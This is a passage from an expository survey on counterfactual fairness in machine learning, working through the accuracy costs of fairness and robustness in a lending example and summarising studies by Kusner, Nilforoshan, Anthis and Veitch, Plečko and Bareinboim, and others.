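Minimizing this over t gives a predictor whose ordinary loss is 2/(1 − δ²) until δ reaches about 0.58, at which point the best linear predictor becomes constant.

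| Radius δ | Best weight t on U | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss of U + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 2.02 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 2.20 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.67 | 2.97 | 3.66 |
| 0.58 or more | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.98 or more |

A small radius adds little loss, roughly 2δ². At δ = 0.5, the lender accepts an extra loss of 0.67 on ordinary data to reduce its worst-case loss by 0.69. This is worthwhile only if the lender expects conditions close to the worst.

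Requiring both fairness and robustness also raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the adversary can't change anyone's group and the lender has no fairness requirement, the same calculation gives an ordinary loss of 1/(1 − δ²), so a radius of 0.5 adds 0.33 to the loss. The same radius adds twice as much for the fair lender because a given change in U raises squared error more when the errors are already large.

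More data can reduce the loss in accuracy from robustness but not from fairness. If the lender shrinks the radius in proportion to 1/√N as its sample size N grows, the extra loss from the radius falls in proportion to 1/N. Ignoring 2A adds 1 to the loss no matter how many applicants the lender observes.

### Errors in the causal model

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* also bounds the cost of estimating twins incorrectly. The lender averages the most accurate predictions for the applicant and the estimated twin. Let ε be the largest error in any twin's features, and let L be the fastest rate at which the most accurate prediction changes with the features. The average difference between true twins' predictions is then at most Lε, and the squared error exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

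p(1 − p) × (L²ε² + 2Lε × E|m₁(U) − m₀(U)|).

Suppose the lender believes that group membership adds 2.1 points to the score instead of 2. It predicts U + 1.05 in group 0 and U + 0.95 in group 1. Twins' predictions differ by 0.1 and the loss is 2.1025, so both bounds hold with equality. If the lender believes the effect is 1.9 points, it predicts U + 0.95 in group 0 and U + 1.05 in group 1. Twins' predictions again differ by 0.1, but the loss is only 1.9025. A lender that underestimates the effect of group membership will therefore also underestimate how much accuracy it must give up to be fair, and it can't use accuracy to check its causal model.

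In the earlier example where half a point of the gap has a hidden common cause, the lender loses more accuracy than fairness requires and still treats twins differently. The fair predictor X − 1.5A + 0.75 has a loss of 1.56, while the lender's predictor, X − 2A + 1, has a loss of 2.

Estimated twins can also be unlike anyone in the training data, so the original model may predict badly for them. To address this, the paper adds the estimated twins to the training data with the original person's outcome. This resembles training on the twin loss, but it averages the loss over a person's versions instead of taking the worst one. With correct twins and enough data, both methods give the same best fair predictor.

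### Measurements on law-school and synthetic data

In their law-school study, Kusner and colleagues made an early measurement of the accuracy lost by requiring counterfactual fairness. They trained models on 80% of the students and predicted first-year grades for the rest.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
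| Level 2, using inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3, using residuals | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% to 6% higher than the full model's. Leaving out race and sex raised the error by 2% without making the predictor fair. Even small increases like these could erase much of the full model's improvement over a constant prediction, because much of the variation in grades may be unpredictable from any of these features. The comparison does not include a constant prediction, so it does not show how much of that improvement the fair predictors kept.

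Kusner and colleagues also simulated students under their level 2 model and changed each student's race or sex. The full model's predictions changed noticeably with race but hardly at all with sex, because sex had little effect on earlier grades or exam scores in the fitted model. The formula for the least extra loss implies that fairness adds almost no loss when twins' expected outcomes barely differ. Most of the measured loss in accuracy therefore probably comes from making predictions fair with respect to race.

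In the experiments of *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, averaging the predictions for a person and their twin did better than earlier methods. On synthetic data with known twins, it had the lowest error of the perfectly fair methods. With unlimited data, a model trained on U alone would do equally well, since the expected outcome given U is the same weighted average. The advantage must therefore come from having limited data, probably because a model trained on A and X leaves less variation unexplained. Adding random errors to the twins made every method less fair and less accurate, but averaging remained the best at each error level.

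The paper's other experiment used simulated students modeled on the law-school data, with sex as the protected attribute, and each method had to estimate the twins. The version trained on estimated twins had a lower error than the earlier methods at the same level of unfairness, but ordinary training was still the most accurate.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to achieve counterfactual fairness without asking the user for a causal model. They generated about 1.5 million random causal models, drew a dataset from each, and computed what each person's outcome would have been without the protected attribute's influence. They then trained a neural network to predict these outcomes from the biased data. The network can make predictions for a new dataset without further training.

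On 40% of 600 new synthetic datasets, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, even though some competitors used the true causal model. On the law-school and Adult datasets, changing the protected attribute altered FairPFN's average prediction by less than 0.01. Robertson and colleagues describe its accuracy on these datasets as comparable to that of a model with no fairness requirement.

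The average effect is a weak measure because changes in opposite directions cancel. For individuals, the predicted probability changed by up to nearly 0.05 on the law-school data and 0.2 on Adult, according to causal models that Robertson and colleagues fitted themselves. The network also relies on the assumption that nothing causes the protected attribute, and it behaves like an ordinary classifier when this is false. Since different causal models can fit the same data, its predictions depend on how common each model was in its training. A lender that uses the network therefore still relies on causal assumptions, without stating them.

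### Policies that everyone would reject

An extra loss of 1 may be acceptable in order to treat twins alike. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that the tradeoff is often much worse, because causal fairness rules almost always lead to policies that nobody in a large class of decision-makers would choose.

The main example is a college with a limited number of places. The value of admitting an applicant is the applicant's probability of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. People may disagree about the size of λ, but they agree that it is not negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another policy that they all prefer.

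Suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, half have high scores and an 80% chance of graduating, and half have low scores and a 40% chance. On average, a lottery would admit 50 people from each group, and 60 of the 100 would graduate. The college could instead admit 51 people from the underrepresented group and 49 from the other, taking high scorers first. It would then have a more diverse class and about 80 graduates, so everyone would prefer this policy, whatever their λ.

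Counterfactual fairness can still require the lottery. Suppose every applicant might have had either score as a member of the other group. An applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance of their possible twins. If an applicant has the highest chance of anyone, the average for their twins can match it only if every twin has that chance too, so everyone in the other group must have it. The same argument applied to the other group shows that everyone in the first group must also have it, so all applicants have the same chance.

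In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that the best counterfactually fair policy was such a lottery. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

Their more general theorem also covers rules that do not force a lottery. A policy that is not dominated must admit the best applicants in each group, down to some threshold. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and everybody would approve. A fairness rule imposes several equations on these thresholds, and they can usually all hold only by coincidence. The theorem has three main conditions:

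1. People agree on who is worth admitting at all and on the ranking of applicants within each group. They may disagree only about comparisons between groups.
2. The applicants' actual and counterfactual values have a joint density, so one does not determine the other.
3. The rule compares applicants within a finite number of categories.

Under these conditions the result holds for almost every distribution, in a precise mathematical sense.

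The lending model violates the second condition, because each twin's score is exactly two points away. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception. If changing the group always shifts the score by the same amount, a policy whose thresholds differ by that amount is fair. For example, the lender can approve group 0 applicants with scores of at least 0 and group 1 applicants with scores of at least 2. If it can approve only half of all applicants, anyone who values a group 0 applicant as much as two extra units of repayment will consider this policy the best available, so it is not dominated.

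Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact shifts to be rare. Silva likewise notes that an equation such as X = A + U is a strong assumption, since it gives all versions of a person the same error term. Causally fair DRO and other methods that compute one twin per person need an assumption of this kind. A lender that uses these methods can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only by relying on an assumption that no experiment can test.

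A better reply is that the theorem concerns exact fairness. In the earlier example, where a person's background terms in the two groups had a correlation of ρ, the rule X − 2A ≥ 0 is exactly fair at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.9, 14% of people have a twin who gets the opposite decision, and the only exactly fair policy based on A and X is a lottery. It makes little sense to replace the rule with a lottery because ρ is slightly below 1. Tolerating small differences, as Russell and colleagues do, would let the lender keep a useful policy.

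The class of preferences is also narrower than it first appears, because it covers people who care about graduation and diversity but not those who think that treating a person and their twin alike matters for its own sake. Such people may prefer the dominated policy. The theorem shows what they give up by following their principle, but does not prove the principle wrong. Nilforoshan and colleagues would have the college state how much it values diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. They accept that estimating those results and agreeing on the values would be difficult.

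### When the fair predictor is the most accurate

The argument about dominated policies relies on the estimated chance of graduating being correct. If the data misrepresent one group, a predictor that looks less accurate in the data may be more accurate in the population the college cares about. Anthis and Veitch prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor on biased data can be the most accurate predictor of any kind in an unbiased target population.

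Suppose, as before, that the association between the attribute and the outcome is purely spurious. Let V be the features that the attribute does not affect. In the target population, V contains all the information about the outcome in the available data, so the most accurate predictor uses V alone. A fair predictor also uses V alone, so it is optimal if bias in the data has not changed the relationship between V and the outcome.

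This condition holds under selection on predictors. Under selection on the label, it holds if the outcome is equally common in the biased data and the target population.

The earlier example with V shows why the outcome must be equally common. Half of each group repays, and 80% of applicants with V repay, compared with 20% of the others. If half of group 0's applicants without V are missing from the lender's records, these two rates stay the same there, and a fair predictor learns them correctly. If half of group 0's defaulters are missing instead, 57% of the recorded applicants repay and the two rates become 84% and 25%, so the fair predictor overestimates every applicant's chance of repaying.

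The theorem does not cover measurement error. For example, applicants with V might repay at a rate of 80% in both groups, while the lender records half of group 0's repayments as defaults. The records then show a rate of 40% for group 0 and 80% for group 1. A fair predictor gives these applicants the average, 60%, which is 20 percentage points too low for both groups.

Anthis and Veitch also measured accuracy in their experiment with simulated bias on the Adult data. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The last column is for an ordinary predictor trained on the unbiased target data.

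| Bias in the training data | Biased data: ordinary | Biased data: fair | Target: ordinary | Target: fair | Target: trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.8283 | 0.7695 | 0.8031 | 0.8204 | 0.8674 |
| Selection on label | 0.8771 | 0.8610 | 0.8566 | 0.8663 | 0.8655 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.8659 | 0.8658 | 0.8700 | 0.8699 | 0.8680 |

Under measurement error, the fair predictor was almost six percentage points less accurate than the ordinary predictor on the biased data but nearly two points more accurate on the target population. This gain recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that the ordinary predictor lost by training on biased data. Under selection on the label, the fair predictor was as accurate as the one trained on the target population. Under selection on predictors, fairness made no measurable difference to accuracy on either population.

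A lender that tests a fair predictor on its own biased records can therefore mistake an improvement in accuracy for a decline. But this argument depends on the gap between groups in the records being an artifact. In the lending model, group membership does affect repayment, so correcting the records would not eliminate the extra loss of 1. Determining whether fairness reduces accuracy requires the same causal knowledge as achieving fairness.

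### The cost of each causal path

When the protected attribute affects the outcome, removing some of its effects may reduce accuracy less than removing others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide the total extra loss among the causal paths that a fairness rule blocks. They also calculate how much blocking each path reduces the difference between the groups' average predictions.

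Suppose group membership adds 1 directly to repayment, as well as 2 points to the credit score:

Y = A + X + e.

The best predictor is A + X, with a loss of 1 and a gap of 3 between the groups' average predictions. Removing the direct effect from this linear predictor and choosing the best constant term gives X + 0.5, which has a loss of 1.25 and a gap of 2. Removing the indirect effect as well leaves only a constant, with a loss of 4.25 and no gap. The increase in loss from removing each effect depends on which is removed first.

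| Order | Extra loss from removing direct effect | Extra loss from removing indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 0.25 | 3 |
| Indirect effect first | 1.25 | 2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Plečko and Bareinboim show that their method of dividing the loss is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, which here averages the extra loss from removing each effect over all possible orders of removal. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the extra loss. In the lender example, removing the direct effect reduces the gap by 1/0.75, or about 1.3, per unit of extra loss, while removing the indirect effect reduces it by 2/2.5, or 0.8.

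This accounting is stricter than counterfactual fairness because it requires each effect to be zero, while counterfactual fairness lets the direct effect cancel the indirect one. Under counterfactual fairness, the lender could use U + 1.5, which gives twins the same prediction and has a loss of 3.25. Blocking the paths separately raises the loss by 1, because a linear predictor can then no longer use U, which has a variance of 1. For nonlinear predictors, Plečko and Bareinboim constrain only average effects, so individual twins may still get different predictions.

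Measuring the loss of accuracy from removing each causal path's effect is useful in law. Under American disparate impact law, an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, and the outcome depends partly on whether a less discriminatory practice would work equally well. Plečko and Bareinboim write that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification. An employer that knows the loss for each path can make this argument about one path without defending every effect of the protected attribute.

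Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from several real datasets that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. Some other studies report little or no trade-off, but they point out that these studies often enforce equalized odds or calibration. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so enforcing it may reduce accuracy only slightly when outcomes are easy to predict. But a perfect predictor of repayment in the lending model would still violate counterfactual fairness.

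### Trade-offs as conflicts between invariances

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general explanation of such trade-offs. They describe fairness, robustness and privacy as invariances, meaning that a model's behavior should stay the same under certain changes. For fairness, the protected attribute changes, and for robustness, the environment in which people use the model changes. Training for accuracy on one dataset encourages a model to use every signal that predicts the outcome in that dataset. A trade-off appears when a predictive signal also varies under one of these changes.

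They recommend using a causal model to decide which signals to ignore, and judging accuracy by how well a model predicts after the relevant changes. They illustrate this with a simulation of hospital readmissions. In the simulation, age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for prediction, and insurance type, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. Some measurements also reflect how a particular hospital keeps its records.

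A method that penalized any dependence on age weakened the laboratory signal along with the proxy. It lost considerable accuracy and was no more robust at a new hospital. A method that used the causal graph to remove only the unfair and unstable signals did best on fairness and privacy. A third method, which used only partial causal knowledge but trained on data from several hospitals, was more robust at the new hospital. Binkyte and colleagues chose this single causal model to illustrate their argument, so the simulation does not show how often causal knowledge would help as much in other settings.

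They also concede that causal knowledge can't resolve every conflict, since people may consider it unfair to use an effect even if it is real. The lender faces this problem. When group membership changes from 0 to 1, its prediction must rise by 2 to be accurate for both an applicant and the twin, but must stay the same to be fair.
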